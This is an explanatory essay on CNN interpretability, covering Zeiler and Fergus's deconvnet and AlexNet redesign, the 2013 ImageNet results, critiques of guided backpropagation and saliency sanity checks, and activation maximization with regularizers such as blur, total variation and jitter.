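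The fairest comparison is between the replica and the single new network, whose top-5 errors are 18.1% and 16.5%, respectively. The 1.6-point difference is 800 of the 50,000 validation images. Chance variation in which images are in the set would typically account for only about 0.2 points. Zeiler and Fergus don't report how much the error varies between training runs, but the new design is also better by 1.1 points when five networks are averaged.

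The six-network ensemble's 14.8% test error is less useful for judging the new first layer, because it also reflects the averaging and the much larger layers 3 to 5 in one of the networks.

The new network also fits its training images better than the replica does, with a top-1 error of 33.1% compared with 35.1%. The improvement on the validation images is nearly the same. The change must therefore have done more than keep the network from memorizing particular photographs. More information from the first layer could explain the better fit, but so could a larger number of weights.

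### Whether the smaller filters and stride caused the improvement

The new network has more weights than AlexNet because it isn't split between two GPUs. Removing the split doubles the number of weights in layers 2, 4 and 5 and lets every layer-2 unit combine color filters with black-and-white ones.

The replica and the new network therefore differ in the filter width, the strides of two layers and the connections of three. The filter cap may also differ, since Zeiler and Fergus describe it for the new network but don't state whether the replica had it. They tested ten variants of the two networks, but each one alters or removes layers between 3 and 7, so no run changes only the filter size or only the stride.

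Extra weights probably don't account for the whole 1.6 points, though the evidence is indirect. In one of the ten variants, enlarging layers 3 to 5 of the new network gave those layers about 3.4 times as many weights but lowered the top-5 error by only 0.5 points. Removing AlexNet's split adds far fewer weights, about 1.4 million. This argument isn't conclusive, because extra weights may have been more useful in the smaller AlexNet, and the new connections in layer 2 may matter for reasons other than their number.

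Another experiment suggests that size can matter more. In *Systematic evaluation of CNN advances on the ImageNet*, Mishkin, Sergievskiy and Matas (2016) trained many variants of Caffe's copy of AlexNet on images 128 pixels wide. Widening the network by a factor of √2, which roughly doubles the weights between convolutional layers, raised its top-1 accuracy from 47.1% to 50.6%. That 3.5-point gain is larger than the 2.1-point gain of Zeiler and Fergus's network over the replica. But the networks trained on small images started from a much lower accuracy, and widening them also added feature maps, which removing the split does not do.

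Chatfield and colleagues compared two networks without a split, both trained the same way. Their "fast" network has 11×11 first-layer filters with a stride of 4 and a top-5 error of 16.7%. Their "medium" network has 7×7 first-layer filters with a stride of 2, like Zeiler and Fergus's, and an error of 13.7%. The split can't explain this difference of 3 points. But the medium network also has 96 first-layer filters instead of 64 and twice as many filters in each of layers 3 to 5, which gives it about three times as many convolutional weights overall.

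The fast network almost matches Zeiler and Fergus's 16.5% error while keeping the large filters and the stride of 4. Chatfield and colleagues think their networks did better than similar earlier ones because the training crops came from the whole photograph instead of only its central square. The change in cropping may therefore have reduced the error about as much as the redesign did.

*OverFeat* (2013) contains a similar comparison with the same limitation. Its "fast" model has a top-5 error of 16.39% and its "accurate" model 14.18%, when both process each image at the same four scales. Chatfield and colleagues describe the accurate model as having 7×7 filters and a stride of 2. It is also bigger than the fast model, with more features and layers.

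Mishkin and colleagues came closer to separating fine detail from the number of positions. They enlarged the input images but increased the first layer's filter width and stride to match, so that the pooled maps stayed the same size. Most of the benefit of larger images disappeared, so it had come mainly from the extra positions in the later maps and much less from finer detail. This suggests that Zeiler and Fergus gained more from the smaller stride than from the smaller filters, since the stride determines the number of positions. However, their redesign adds positions only in the first layer, whereas larger images add them throughout the network.

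A direct test would require training AlexNet with each combination of filter width, stride and connections while keeping everything else fixed. With two options for each, that would mean training eight networks, and training one took more than a week at the time.

The evidence does support the more modest claim that the pictures were useful for deciding what to try. They drew attention to a real weakness, since a stride of 4 necessarily misrepresents fine stripes, and the network that Zeiler and Fergus designed in response was clearly better than AlexNet. But nobody can tell from these results how much of the 1.6-point improvement came from correcting the faults the pictures showed. Zeiler and Fergus also don't report how many other designs they tried or whether any change prompted by the pictures failed.

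### The confusion with the 2013 contest winner

Clarifai won the 2013 ImageNet contest, although many accounts name this network as the winner. For example, lecture slides by Krishna (2025) list "Zeiler & Fergus," with eight layers, among the winners. Clarifai was a separate entry with Zeiler as its only listed team member. In the 2014 version of their paper, Zeiler and Fergus give Clarifai's error as 11.7% and describe their own model as "some way short of the winner."

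The confusion is understandable because Zeiler and Fergus also entered the contest together, under the name ZF. ImageNet's *Results of ILSVRC2013*, the official results page, gives these top-5 test errors:

| Entry | Top-5 error |
|---|---|
| Clarifai, several networks and one trained on 5,000 categories | 11.20% |
| Clarifai, several networks | 11.74% |
| Clarifai, one network | 12.54% |
| National University of Singapore, best entry | 12.95% |
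| ZF, five networks with four different designs | 13.51% |
| ZF, five networks of the same size | 14.08% |

ZF's best entry placed it third among the teams. A single Clarifai network did better than ZF's five combined, so averaging more networks can't explain Clarifai's lead. Zeiler wrote that the winning entry had 65 million weights and trained for ten days on one GPU, but he didn't give the layer sizes. The network in the paper is therefore not a published version of the winner.

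The deconvnet played a part in the victory. Both teams' descriptions credit it with helping them choose their designs, and the contest organizers repeat this about Clarifai in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014). As with the redesign of AlexNet, there is no comparison with designs chosen without the pictures, so Clarifai's result doesn't measure how much the pictures helped.

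### Later first layers

Filters of 7×7 pixels with a stride of 2 remained common long after AlexNet fell out of use. The residual networks that He and colleagues introduced in 2015 begin with 64 such filters, followed by max pooling. These networks became a standard choice for image recognition, so many later models had a first layer much like Zeiler and Fergus's.

A smaller stride reduces aliasing by taking more samples. The usual method in signal processing is to blur a signal before sampling it, which removes patterns too fine for the samples to represent. Richard Zhang applied this to neural networks in *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again* (2019). Suppose a feature map contains the repeating row 0, 0, 1, 1. Max pooling over separate pairs gives 0, 1, 0, 1, but if the row moves by one position, every output becomes 1. Zhang's method takes the maximum at every position,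 blurs the result, and then discards every second value. With blur weights of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, the original row gives 0.5, 1, 0.5, 1, and the shifted row gives 0.75 throughout. The largest change in any output falls from 1 to 0.25. Zhang found that this made several networks' answers more stable when an image shifted slightly, and also improved their accuracy on ImageNet.

Vision transformers seem to contradict the case for a small stride, because they recognize images very well with a large one. A common version has patches 16 pixels wide, so its stride is 16. By the sampling rule, each of its feature maps would misrepresent any stripes with a period under 32 pixels.

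The number of filters is part of the explanation. The table shows how many numbers each network passes to its next layer for every color value in the image, after any pooling.

| Network | First-layer filters | Stride | Distance between outputs after pooling (pixels) | Outputs per input value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 96, each 11×11 | 4 | 8 | 0.5 |
| Zeiler and Fergus | 96, each 7×7 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
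| Residual network | 64, each 7×7 | 2 | 4 | 1.3 |
| Vision transformer | 768, each 16×16 | 16 | 16 | 1 |

The base-size vision transformer turns the 768 values of a 16×16 color patch into 768 numbers, without a ReLU or pooling. If this step is reversible, later layers can recover every detail of the patch, even though each map alone is aliased. AlexNet passes on only half as many numbers as it receives, so it must lose some information. A large stride is therefore more harmful when a layer has few filters relative to the area it skips, or when pooling follows.

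Patches can keep all the information in an image without making it easy to use. If the image moves by one pixel, the contents of every patch change, and the transformer has to learn that the object is the same. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* reports that vision transformers trained only on ImageNet were a few percentage points less accurate than residual networks of similar size, but caught up after training on much larger collections. That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the patches, because transformers also differ from convolutional networks in all their later layers.

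## Whether deconvolutional pictures show what a unit detects

The deconvnet's pictures helped Zeiler and Fergus improve AlexNet, but they may not show what a particular unit detects. Each picture starts from a photograph that excites the unit, and the deconvnet reuses information from that photograph on the way back to the pixels, so it might draw a convincing piece of the photograph for almost any unit. Zeiler and Fergus reported one experiment that tests their pictures, and later researchers ran others in which they changed the unit, the photograph or the network's weights.

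### Covering parts of a photograph

Zeiler and Fergus slid a gray square over a photograph and ran the network again for each position of the square. Each time, they recorded the probability of the correct category and the most probable category. They also recorded the total activation of the layer-5 feature map that had responded most strongly to the uncovered photograph. If the deconvnet's picture shows what activates the map, covering the pictured region should lower that total. The table gives their three examples.

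| Correct category | What the strongest layer-5 map picks out | Where the square lowers the category's probability most |
|---|---|---|
| Pomeranian | the dog's face | the dog's face |
| Car wheel | text on the car | the wheel |
| Afghan hound | faces | the dog |

The feature map's activation dropped strongly when the square covered the region shown in the map's deconvolutional picture. The network's answer depended on both the object and its surroundings. When the square hid the Pomeranian's face but not the ball in the same photograph, the most probable category became "tennis ball."

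The other two photographs show that the strongest feature map may not reveal which part of an image matters most to the network's answer. Text on the car activated the strongest map, but hiding the wheel lowered the probability of "car wheel" more than hiding the text did. Zeiler and Fergus attribute the Afghan hound result to the classifier's use of many feature maps. Even an accurate picture of one map can therefore mislead someone about why the network chose a category.

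Zeiler and Fergus concluded that this experiment validates their other pictures, but it supports a narrower claim because it covers only three maps and mainly tests location. A drop in activation shows that the map responds to something in the covered region, but not that it responds to the shapes and colors the deconvnet draws there. A plain crop of the same region would have passed the test equally well.

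### The same part of five dogs' faces

A second experiment asked whether the network treats the same part of different dogs in a similar way. Zeiler and Fergus took five random photographs of dogs facing the camera. They covered the right eye in each, then the left eye, the nose, and random parts of the dog. If xᵢ is a layer's output for photograph i and x̃ᵢ its output for the covered version, the effect of covering is

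εᵢ = xᵢ − x̃ᵢ.

They compared the signs of these effects across all pairs of photographs:

Δ = Σ H(sign(εᵢ), sign(εⱼ)), for i ≠ j,

where the Hamming distance H counts the entries that differ. If the signs are (+, −, 0, +) for one dog and (+, −, +, +) for another, one entry in four differs. A low score means that covering a part changes the layer's output in a consistent way. The table gives the mean scores.

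| Covered part | Layer 5 | Layer 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Right eye | 0.067 ± 0.007 | 0.069 ± 0.015 |
| Left eye | 0.069 ± 0.007 | 0.068 ± 0.013 |
| Nose | 0.079 ± 0.017 | 0.069 ± 0.011 |
| Random part | 0.107 ± 0.017 | 0.073 ± 0.014 |

In layer 5, covering an eye had a more consistent effect across dogs than covering a random part, and covering the nose came in between. Zeiler and Fergus concluded that the layer establishes some correspondence between the same parts of different dogs. In layer 7, consistency hardly differed between the parts, perhaps because the upper layers are learning to tell breeds apart.

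Position could explain some of the layer-5 result. The dogs all face the camera, so their left eyes are probably in similar places, while the random parts may be anywhere. Layer 5's outputs still correspond to positions in the image, so covering the same place in every photograph would tend to change the same outputs even if no unit detected eyes. The experiment also measures a whole layer without using the deconvnet, so it can't validate the pictures. Zeiler and Fergus left the experiment out of the 2014 conference version.

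### Guided backpropagation

Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, showed how much the deconvnet depends on its switches. They trained an ImageNet network that shrinks its maps using convolutions with a stride of 2 or more instead of max pooling. It had fewer than 10 million weights and a top-1 error of 41.2%, close to AlexNet's 40.7%. A network without pooling has no switches, so the deconvnet can project a unit back to pixels without using a photograph.

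Deconvolution without a photograph produced recognizable patterns for the first three layers, but no sharp structure for higher ones. Springenberg and colleagues reasoned that a higher unit responds to many different patterns, so no single picture can represent it, and a photograph is needed to select one of them. They pointed out that when a deconvnet uses switches, its picture depends on the photograph and does not directly show what the unit has learned.

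Their alternative, guided backpropagation, applies both the deconvnet's rule and the gradient's rule at the ReLU. For the three units used earlier to compare those rules, with forward values (2, −1, 3) and backward signals (−1, 4, 5), it passes down (0, 0, 5), because only the third unit was active and received a positive signal.

The photograph determines which ReLUs are active, and guided backpropagation uses this pattern in place of the switches. To compare the methods, Springenberg and colleagues inserted 2×2 max pooling into their trained network. Guided backpropagation worked equally well with and without switches, while the deconvnet failed completely without them. Adding the pooling after training may have put the deconvnet at a disadvantage, so they repeated the comparison on Caffe's copy of AlexNet, which was trained with pooling. Guided backpropagation again gave cleaner pictures.

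All these comparisons concern how clear a picture looks. Guided backpropagation takes extra information from the photograph, so its pictures could be sharper simply because they contain more of the photograph.

### A different unit with the same photograph

Mahendran and Vedaldi (2016), in *Salient deconvolutional networks*, separated the unit's contribution from the photograph's. They treated a picture as a function of two inputs,

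picture = P(e, r),

where e specifies the unit and r is the information stored during the forward pass. For the deconvnet, r consists of the switches. For the gradient, it also includes which ReLUs were active. If the picture shows what the unit detects, changing e while keeping r fixed should change it noticeably.

Mahendran and Vedaldi ran a photograph of a house through AlexNet and stored r, the information from the forward pass that the backward projection reuses. They then projected back from the most active unit, from a second unit chosen at random, and from a random positive mixture of all the units. The three pictures barely differed, whether they were made with the deconvnet, the gradient, or a combination of the two that works much like guided backpropagation. The pictures were more alike when the projection started from the category scores than when it started from the last pooling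 layer.

The six-pixel network used earlier to explain the deconvnet shows how this can happen. For the image (0, 3, 0, 0, 3, 0), a second-layer unit that adds its two inputs has the picture

(−12, 24, −12, −12, 24, −12).

Suppose that another unit gives the first input three times the weight of the second. Its picture is

(−72, 144, −72, −24, 48, −24).

Both pictures contain the same two lines in the same places, and only the balance between the lines differs. The switches determine where the lines appear, and the first-layer filter determines what they look like. A unit deep in AlexNet can mix hundreds of maps, so it could in principle alter the picture far more, but Mahendran and Vedaldi found little change.

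They also trained networks to reconstruct photographs with the help of the stored information, to measure how much of a photograph it contains. The reconstruction error was 36% lower with the switches than with the ReLU pattern, and using both gave an error 15% lower than the switches alone. The large contribution of the switches fits Zeiler's earlier experiments with random pooling positions.

In a further test, Mahendran and Vedaldi checked whether the pictures at least show where the main object is. They used 4,276 ImageNet photographs with known object outlines. For each photograph, they projected the most active category unit back to the pixels and gave the result to a segmentation program. They scored the output by dividing the area shared by the predicted and true objects by the area covered by either. The gradient scored 57.1% and the deconvnet 48.3%, barely more than the 46.3% for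 a fixed blob that ignored the photograph. The deconvnet also labeled fewer pixels correctly than the blob did, 75.9% compared with 79.0%.

The segmentation result is less damaging to Zeiler and Fergus's work because they projected units in convolutional layers rather than category scores. Each of those units has a limited receptive field, so its picture is always confined to one region. But Mahendran and Vedaldi point out that this comes from the network's design and would be the same with random weights. They compared the pictures by eye, and their deconvnet pictures were less sharp than the published ones, possibly because they could not obtain Zeiler and Fergus's network.

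Shu (2026), in *Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference in CNN Classifiers*, reports a related result for four later networks. Shu projected single feature maps from the deepest stage back to the pixels, using a gradient with learned corrections to brightness and contrast. Each map's picture retained the whole scene, although the pictures differed in texture, color and emphasis. Shu then combined the pictures using the classifier's weights for the maps. Positively and negatively weighted maps both produced foreground and background, but their sum concentrated on the foreground because much of the shared scene canceled out.

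This suggests that the differences between units' pictures are more informative than any one picture. However, Shu trained the corrections to reproduce the photograph. This may favor pictures that contain the whole scene, although the corrections cannot add shapes. Shu also projected every position of a map at once, while Zeiler and Fergus projected a single activation from a smaller region.

### How random filters can redraw a photograph

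Nie, Zhang and Patel explained why such pictures resemble the photograph in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*. They began with an untrained network that has one convolutional layer, a ReLU and a fully connected layer, all with random weights. For guided backpropagation, the argument has four steps:

1. On the way up, the ReLU keeps only those filters that give a positive sum for a patch of the photograph. These filters all resemble the patch at least slightly.
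2. On the way down, the method multiplies each of these filters by the signal from above and adds the results. Because it discards negative signals, it never subtracts a filter.
3. The filters differ from the patch in random ways. With enough filters, these differences cancel, and the sum has the same pattern as the patch.
4. The same thing happens at every patch, so the whole photograph reappears, whichever category the signal started from.

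For example, suppose a two-pixel patch is (1, 0) and the filters are (1, 2), (1, −2), (−1, 2) and (−1, −2). Only the first two filters give a positive sum, and their average is (1, 0), the patch itself. The plain gradient keeps negative signals from higher layers, so it can subtract filters. If the signals are 1 and −1, it gives (1, 2) − (1, −2) = (0, 4), which does not resemble the patch.

For random filters w whose weights follow a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation c, the average contribution at a patch y is

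E[w · 1(w · y > 0)] = (c/√(2π)) · y/‖y‖,

where 1(w · y > 0) is 1 for filters with a positive sum and 0 for the rest. The result has the pattern of the patch but not its contrast, since dividing by ‖y‖ removes the patch's overall strength.

Small filters make this recovery easier because fewer of them can cover the possible directions. In one comparison, a convolutional network with 64 random filters gave a clearer picture than a fully connected network with 70,000 hidden units.

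The deconvnet doesn't use information about which ReLUs were active, so in this simple network it adds filters that resemble the patch to filters that resemble its opposite, and the two groups cancel to leave noise. Max pooling changes this because the largest value in a window is usually positive, so the switches mostly select filters that resemble the patch. The selection is imperfect, which may explain the texture-like artifacts in deconvnet pictures. Nie and colleagues confirmed the prediction with 256 random filters and a photograph of a tabby cat, finding that the deconvnet produced noise without pooling but a recognizable cat when max pooling was included.

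They then ran three tests on VGG-16, a deeper network than AlexNet.

| Test | Gradient | Deconvnet and guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights throughout | noise | the photograph in fine detail |
| Two random categories for each of 10,000 photographs | large average difference between the two pictures | much smaller difference |
| A panda photograph altered so that the network answers "busby," a tall fur hat | the picture changes greatly | the picture hardly changes |

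The first test produced a clear picture from an untrained network, so a clear picture isn't evidence of learned features. In the second, Nie and colleagues used both random and trained weights and got the same result. The third used an adversarial example, an image with changes too small for a person to notice but calculated to cause a wrong answer. If the picture explained the network's answer, it should have changed when the answer did.

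The results for the gradient seem to contradict Mahendran and Vedaldi's finding that gradient pictures also hardly depend on the chosen unit. The difference may come from how each team compared pictures. Two noisy pictures that highlight the same region can look alike but differ at most of their pixels, which would make the measured distance between them large.

The trained network recovered only part of the photograph. Its filters respond to particular patterns, so patches without those patterns drop out of the picture. In an experiment with guided backpropagation, Nie and colleagues loaded VGG-16's trained weights from the bottom layer up and left the remaining layers random. More of the background disappeared as they loaded more convolutional layers, but loading the fully connected layers made almost no further difference. The picture therefore reflects what the convolutional layers have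 learned, though it contains little information about the category.

### Randomized weights and labels

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, turned the use of random weights into a general test. They replaced the weights of Inception v3, a trained ImageNet network, with random ones in 17 stages, from the top layer down. A map that explains the trained network should change as its weights are replaced. Guided backpropagation failed this test. The plain gradient passed, and so did Grad-CAM, which combines the last convolutional layer's feature maps into a coarse map of the regions that support a category.

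The first version of the paper stated that guided backpropagation was not affected by the random weights at all, which Adebayo and colleagues later corrected. The guided backpropagation map does not depend on the higher layers' weights, but randomizing the lower layers distorts it. Even with every layer randomized, the map looks very similar to the photograph.

In a second test, they shuffled the labels of small images such as handwritten digits and trained networks to memorize over 95% of the wrong labels. Guided backpropagation still marked most of the digit as important. Someone who saw only the map could easily have mistaken it for a sensible explanation.

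Adebayo and colleagues also found that some saliency maps closely resemble the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained network. They explained this with a network that applies a single 3×3 filter and a ReLU, then sums the outputs. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which nearby outputs are positive. That pattern is the same throughout a uniform area but changes at an edge, so edges show up in the map whatever the filter's weights are.

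They did not test the deconvnet itself, although *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a 2026 review, credits them with finding that it fails. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) tested it in *When Explanations Lie*. Using 200 ImageNet photographs, they found that its maps, like those of guided backpropagation, do not depend on the weights of later layers.

Sixt and colleagues also proved that some related methods lose information about the category as they work downward. These methods divide a positive score among the units below, so every layer mixes shares without subtracting any. Suppose each layer has two units, and each passes two-thirds of its score to one unit below and one-third to the other. Starting from the first category, the shares might be 0.67 and 0.33 after one layer, and 0.52 and 0.48 after three. Starting from the second category gives the same numbers in reverse, so the two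 maps become nearly identical. The proof doesn't apply to the deconvnet, because its filters keep their negative weights. The evidence about the deconvnet comes from the experiments and from Nie and colleagues' analysis.

Other researchers have questioned how much a failure in these tests means. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports that the outcome depends on the images. Its experiments used images with two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trained a separate network to name each. Guided backpropagation highlighted the object that the network had to name, and its maps differed visibly from those of a random network, so it passed this version of the test, as the gradient did. In an ordinary photograph with one dominant object, the maps from a trained network and a random one have less room to differ.

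The order in which the test randomizes layers also affects the result. According to a revised test's description on ecosyste.ms, an index of scientific software, randomizing from the top down preserves properties of the lower layers that still have their trained weights. The network's output is therefore not fully random.

The order of randomization matters even more for Zeiler and Fergus's pictures, because a layer-5 activation does not depend on layers 6 to 8. A correct picture of it should therefore stay the same when those layers are randomized. The failure at the top of the network counts against using the deconvnet to explain a category, but the relevant test for a picture of a layer-5 unit is to randomize the layers below it. According to Adebayo and colleagues' correction, guided backpropagation does respond to that, though less than one would want.

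The test is now routine in applied work. *AgroVisNet* (2026), which describes a network for recognizing crop diseases in photographs, uses it to show that the network's Grad-CAM maps depend on the learned weights. But *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that a method can pass both of Adebayo and colleagues' tests and still be uninformative.

### Evidence from the nine photographs and from occlusion

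These criticisms don't affect how Zeiler and Fergus chose the nine photographs for each feature map, because the selection didn't use the deconvnet. Mahendran and Vedaldi accept that such an image already represents the unit before it is projected back. If all nine patches show dogs' faces, this is unlikely to be chance. Even if one in ten photographs showed a dog's face, the probability that nine random photographs all would is one in a billion.

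The photograph patches themselves show the progression from textures in layer 3 to animal parts and whole objects in layers 4 and 5. But the nine patches for a map can't establish which of their shared properties excites the map. If all nine show keyboards, the map could be detecting keyboards or just grids of small squares.

The criticism matters most where Zeiler and Fergus relied on the deconvnet to narrow down what a unit detects. The projections for one layer-5 map showed grass and left out the foreground objects, which surely had edges of their own, so the deconvnet did more than redraw the patch. But if the network's convolutional filters respond well to grass, it could be prominent in the pictures of many other maps too. To rule this out, one could project a different map from the same place in the same photographs, or cover the grass and measure the first map's activation. Zeiler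 and Fergus report neither check for this map.

There is even less support for their interpretation that the exaggerated eyes and noses in the dog pictures help the network tell categories apart. Eyes and noses are small, dark shapes with strong edges, so partial image recovery would emphasize them anyway. The Pomeranian experiment shows that a dog's face can matter to the network's answer, but the square didn't separate the eyes and nose from the rest of the face.

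Occlusion avoids the problems of the backward pass because it covers part of the photograph and measures how the unit's response changes. Researchers still use it as a reference for newer methods. For example, *Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability* (2026) compares its maps with occlusion maps on 500 ImageNet photographs, because occlusion directly measures how removing part of an image changes the output.

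However, the result depends on how one covers the image. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of saliency maps for breast MRI scans, warns that filling regions with a fixed value can confound such tests. It also lists the size of the altered regions, the filling, and whether one tracks the predicted or the correct category as choices that affect the outcome. Zeiler and Fergus's gray square is a fixed filling, and it adds four straight edges that were not in the photograph, so a drop in activation could partly be a reaction to the square. Repeating the experiment with blurred or textured patches of several sizes would show how much the square itself contributes.

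The network may also reach its answer for an altered image through different internal computations. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) therefore recommends checking whether the network's internal activations still resemble those for the original image. Zeiler and Fergus's experiment partly did this by recording a layer-5 feature map along with the category's probability.

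## Images generated to excite a chosen unit

Activation maximization starts from a blank or random image and changes the pixels step by step until a chosen unit responds strongly, while the network's weights stay fixed. Deconvnet pictures and occlusion tests instead start from a photograph, which makes it hard to separate what a unit detects from what the photograph happens to contain.

### The first synthesized images

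Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, posed the task as

x* = argmax h(x), subject to ‖x‖ = ρ,

where h(x) is the unit's activation for the image x, and ρ fixes the image's length, the square root of the sum of its squared pixel values. Without this limit, one could often keep raising the activation just by increasing the contrast. For a first-layer unit the solution is the filter itself, so the method extends the printed filters to deeper layers.

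Erhan and colleagues generated such images for networks with three hidden layers, trained without labels on 28×28 images of handwritten digits or 12×12 patches of photographs. They started with random pixels, then repeatedly moved the image along the gradient of the unit's activation and rescaled it to the average norm of the training images until the activation stopped rising. The images for some third-layer units showed digit-like shapes in the networks trained on digits and corners in those trained on photographs.

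Erhan and colleagues ran the method from nine random starting points for each unit, and most led to roughly the same pattern. This surprised them, because a third-layer unit's activation could have many separate peaks. With 20×20 patches, different starting points no longer led to the same pattern, and they suspected that the method had worked before only because the smaller images were so simple. AlexNet's input has more than 100 times as many pixels as a 20×20 patch.

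The synthesized images also showed that one network was better than its first layer made it look. Its first-layer filters for photographs looked poor, but its second-layer images included patterns like Gabor functions.

### A cat detector learned without labels

*Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning* (Le, Ranzato and colleagues, 2011) trained a network with a billion weights, without labels, on one frame from each of 10 million YouTube videos. The network learned to reconstruct its input from sparse features, much as in sparse coding.

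They then searched the trained network for units that distinguished cat faces from other images, using a test set of 10,000 cat faces and 18,409 other images. For each unit they tried 20 thresholds, counted every image above the threshold as a cat, and kept the best accuracy. They did the same for human faces and bodies.

| | Human faces | Cat faces | Human bodies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answering "no" | 64.8% | 64.8% | 64.8% |
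| Best unit with random weights | 67.0% | 66.0% | 66.5% |
| Best of 100,000 image patches used as filters | 74.0% | 67.8% | 68.1% |
| Best unit after training | 81.7% | 74.6% | 76.8% |

Gradient ascent on the best cat unit, with the image's length fixed at 1, produced a picture of a cat's face.

The unit is a modest detector, about ten percentage points better than always answering "no." Le and colleagues also chose the unit and its threshold on the same images they used to test it, which inflates its score. But the network with random weights, scored the same way, reached only 66.0%, so training clearly mattered. When they removed training frames that contained human faces, the best face unit fell from 81.7% to 72.5%, so it depended on those faces. They needed labels to find the units, though not to train the network.

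### Category scores and the softmax

In a network trained with labels, nobody has to search for the right output unit, because each one belongs to a known category. Simonyan and colleagues applied activation maximization to the categories of an ImageNet network similar to AlexNet. Instead of fixing the image's length, they penalized it:

I* = argmax S_c(I) − λ‖I‖²,

where S_c(I) is the score for category c and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If the score were a simple weighted sum w · I, the solution would be w/(2λ), and a larger λ would only make the picture fainter. In a real network λ can also change the pattern. They started from an image of zeros and added the average training image to the result.

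S_c is the score before the softmax. The probability after it is

P_c = exp(S_c) / Σₖ exp(Sₖ).

A category's probability can rise even if the image gains nothing that belongs to the category. Suppose a network has only two categories, dog and cat, and both have a score of 5, so the probability of "dog" is 50%. If a change to the image lowers the cat score to 0 and leaves the dog score at 5, the probability of "dog" rises to 99.3%. Simonyan and colleagues also tried maximizing the probability, but the pictures were less clear.

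In their survey of these methods, *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019) prefer the probability for some purposes. An image that maximizes the score for "hartebeest" is likely to excite the unit for "impala" too, since the two antelopes look alike, and it may leave out whatever distinguishes a hartebeest. The raw score is therefore suited to finding what excites a unit, but the probability is better for finding what excites it more than its neighbors.

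### One step of the ascent

A single step is easy to follow in the six-pixel network used earlier to explain the deconvnet. The network applies the filter (−1, 2, −1), then a ReLU, then max pooling over pairs, and a second-layer unit adds the two pooled values. Suppose the random starting image is (0.2, 0.1, 0.4, 0.1, 0.3, 0.2).

1. Run the image forward. The filter gives (−0.4, 0.6, −0.5, 0.3), the ReLU leaves (0, 0.6, 0, 0.3), and pooling gives (0.6, 0.3). The unit's activation is 0.9.
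2. Compute the gradient of the activation with respect to each pixel by backpropagation, which gives (0, −1, 2, −2, 2, −1).
3. Add a small multiple of the gradient to the image. A step size of 0.1 gives (0.2, 0, 0.6, −0.1, 0.5, 0.1), and the activation rises to 2.3.
4. Apply the constraint. Shrinking every pixel by 10% gives (0.18, 0, 0.54, −0.09, 0.45, 0.09), with an activation of 2.07.
5. Repeat from step 1 with the new image.

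After many steps the image takes on the pattern of the gradient, two bright lines two pixels apart. A different random start can lead to (−1, 2, −1, −1, 2, −1), with lines three pixels apart. Both patterns are local peaks, because any small change that keeps the image's length the same lowers the activation. At a length of 1, the first pattern gives an activation of 3.74 and the second gives 3.46. Keeping only the strongest result would miss the wider spacing, even though the unit responded equally to plain lines at both spacings in the earlier example.

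### Why unconstrained ascent gives noise

In a large network, limiting only the image's norm or contrast is rarely enough to make the generated image recognizable. Nguyen and colleagues show an image that looks like colored static to a person but that Caffe's copy of AlexNet labels "bell pepper".

An image can strongly excite a unit without containing any recognizable shape, partly because it has so many pixels. An image for this network contains 227×227×3 = 154,587 values, and almost all of them have some effect on the activation. If a slight shift in each value adds 0.0001 to the activation, the total gain is about 15. Training doesn't prevent this because the network learns only from photographs. *Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images* (Mahendran and Vedaldi, 2016) points out that the network's behavior on other kinds of image is essentially unspecified.

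In *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization*, Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2015) offer a tentative explanation for why the noise in these images is so fine-grained, based on first-layer activations. The five edge filters with the lowest frequencies had an average activation of 90, while the five with the highest had 5.4. For both kinds to influence a second-layer unit equally, the weights from the high-frequency filters would have to be about 17 times larger. Backpropagation multiplies by the same weights, so it would change fine patterns much more than coarse ones. They hadn't tested this directly, and the explanation assumes that an average describes a unit's activations well.

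The first layer's stride may also contribute. AlexNet applies its first-layer filters every four pixels, so a fine pattern can line up exactly with that grid and lose its effect if the image shifts by one pixel.

### Blurring, smoothing and shifting

Yosinski and colleagues altered the image after every step of the ascent:

x ← r(x + η ∂a/∂x),

where a is the activation, η the step size and r an operation that makes the image more natural or easier to interpret. They tried four such operations on a close copy of AlexNet:

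- Decay multiplies every pixel by a number slightly below 1, which prevents a few extreme pixels from dominating.
- Blurring removes fine patterns.
- Clipping by size sets the faintest pixels to zero, so that areas the unit doesn't need stay empty.
- Clipping by contribution sets a pixel to zero if removing it would hardly change the activation. Testing every pixel separately would be too slow, so they estimated its contribution by multiplying its value by its gradient.

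They compared 300 random combinations of settings by eye and kept four that complemented one another. The combination they preferred, which produced most of their published pictures, used very weak decay, a blur every fourth step, and no clipping.

Mahendran and Vedaldi instead penalized differences between neighboring pixels, a quantity called total variation:

R = Σ [(x[i, j+1] − x[i, j])² + (x[i+1, j] − x[i, j])²]^(β/2).

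With β = 1, a jump of 4 between two pixels gets the same penalty as four steps of 1, and isolated spikes appeared in their pictures. With β = 2, the penalty is 16 for the jump and 4 in total for the four steps, so brightness changes gradually. They used β = 2 and accepted some loss of sharpness.

They also shifted the image by a small random amount before each step, a technique called jitter that they took from Google's DeepDream work. A pattern that depends on exact alignment with the first layer's grid stops helping to excite the unit when the image shifts, so only patterns that work across shifts keep growing. In their test on AlexNet's "tree frog" unit, jitter produced larger and crisper structures.

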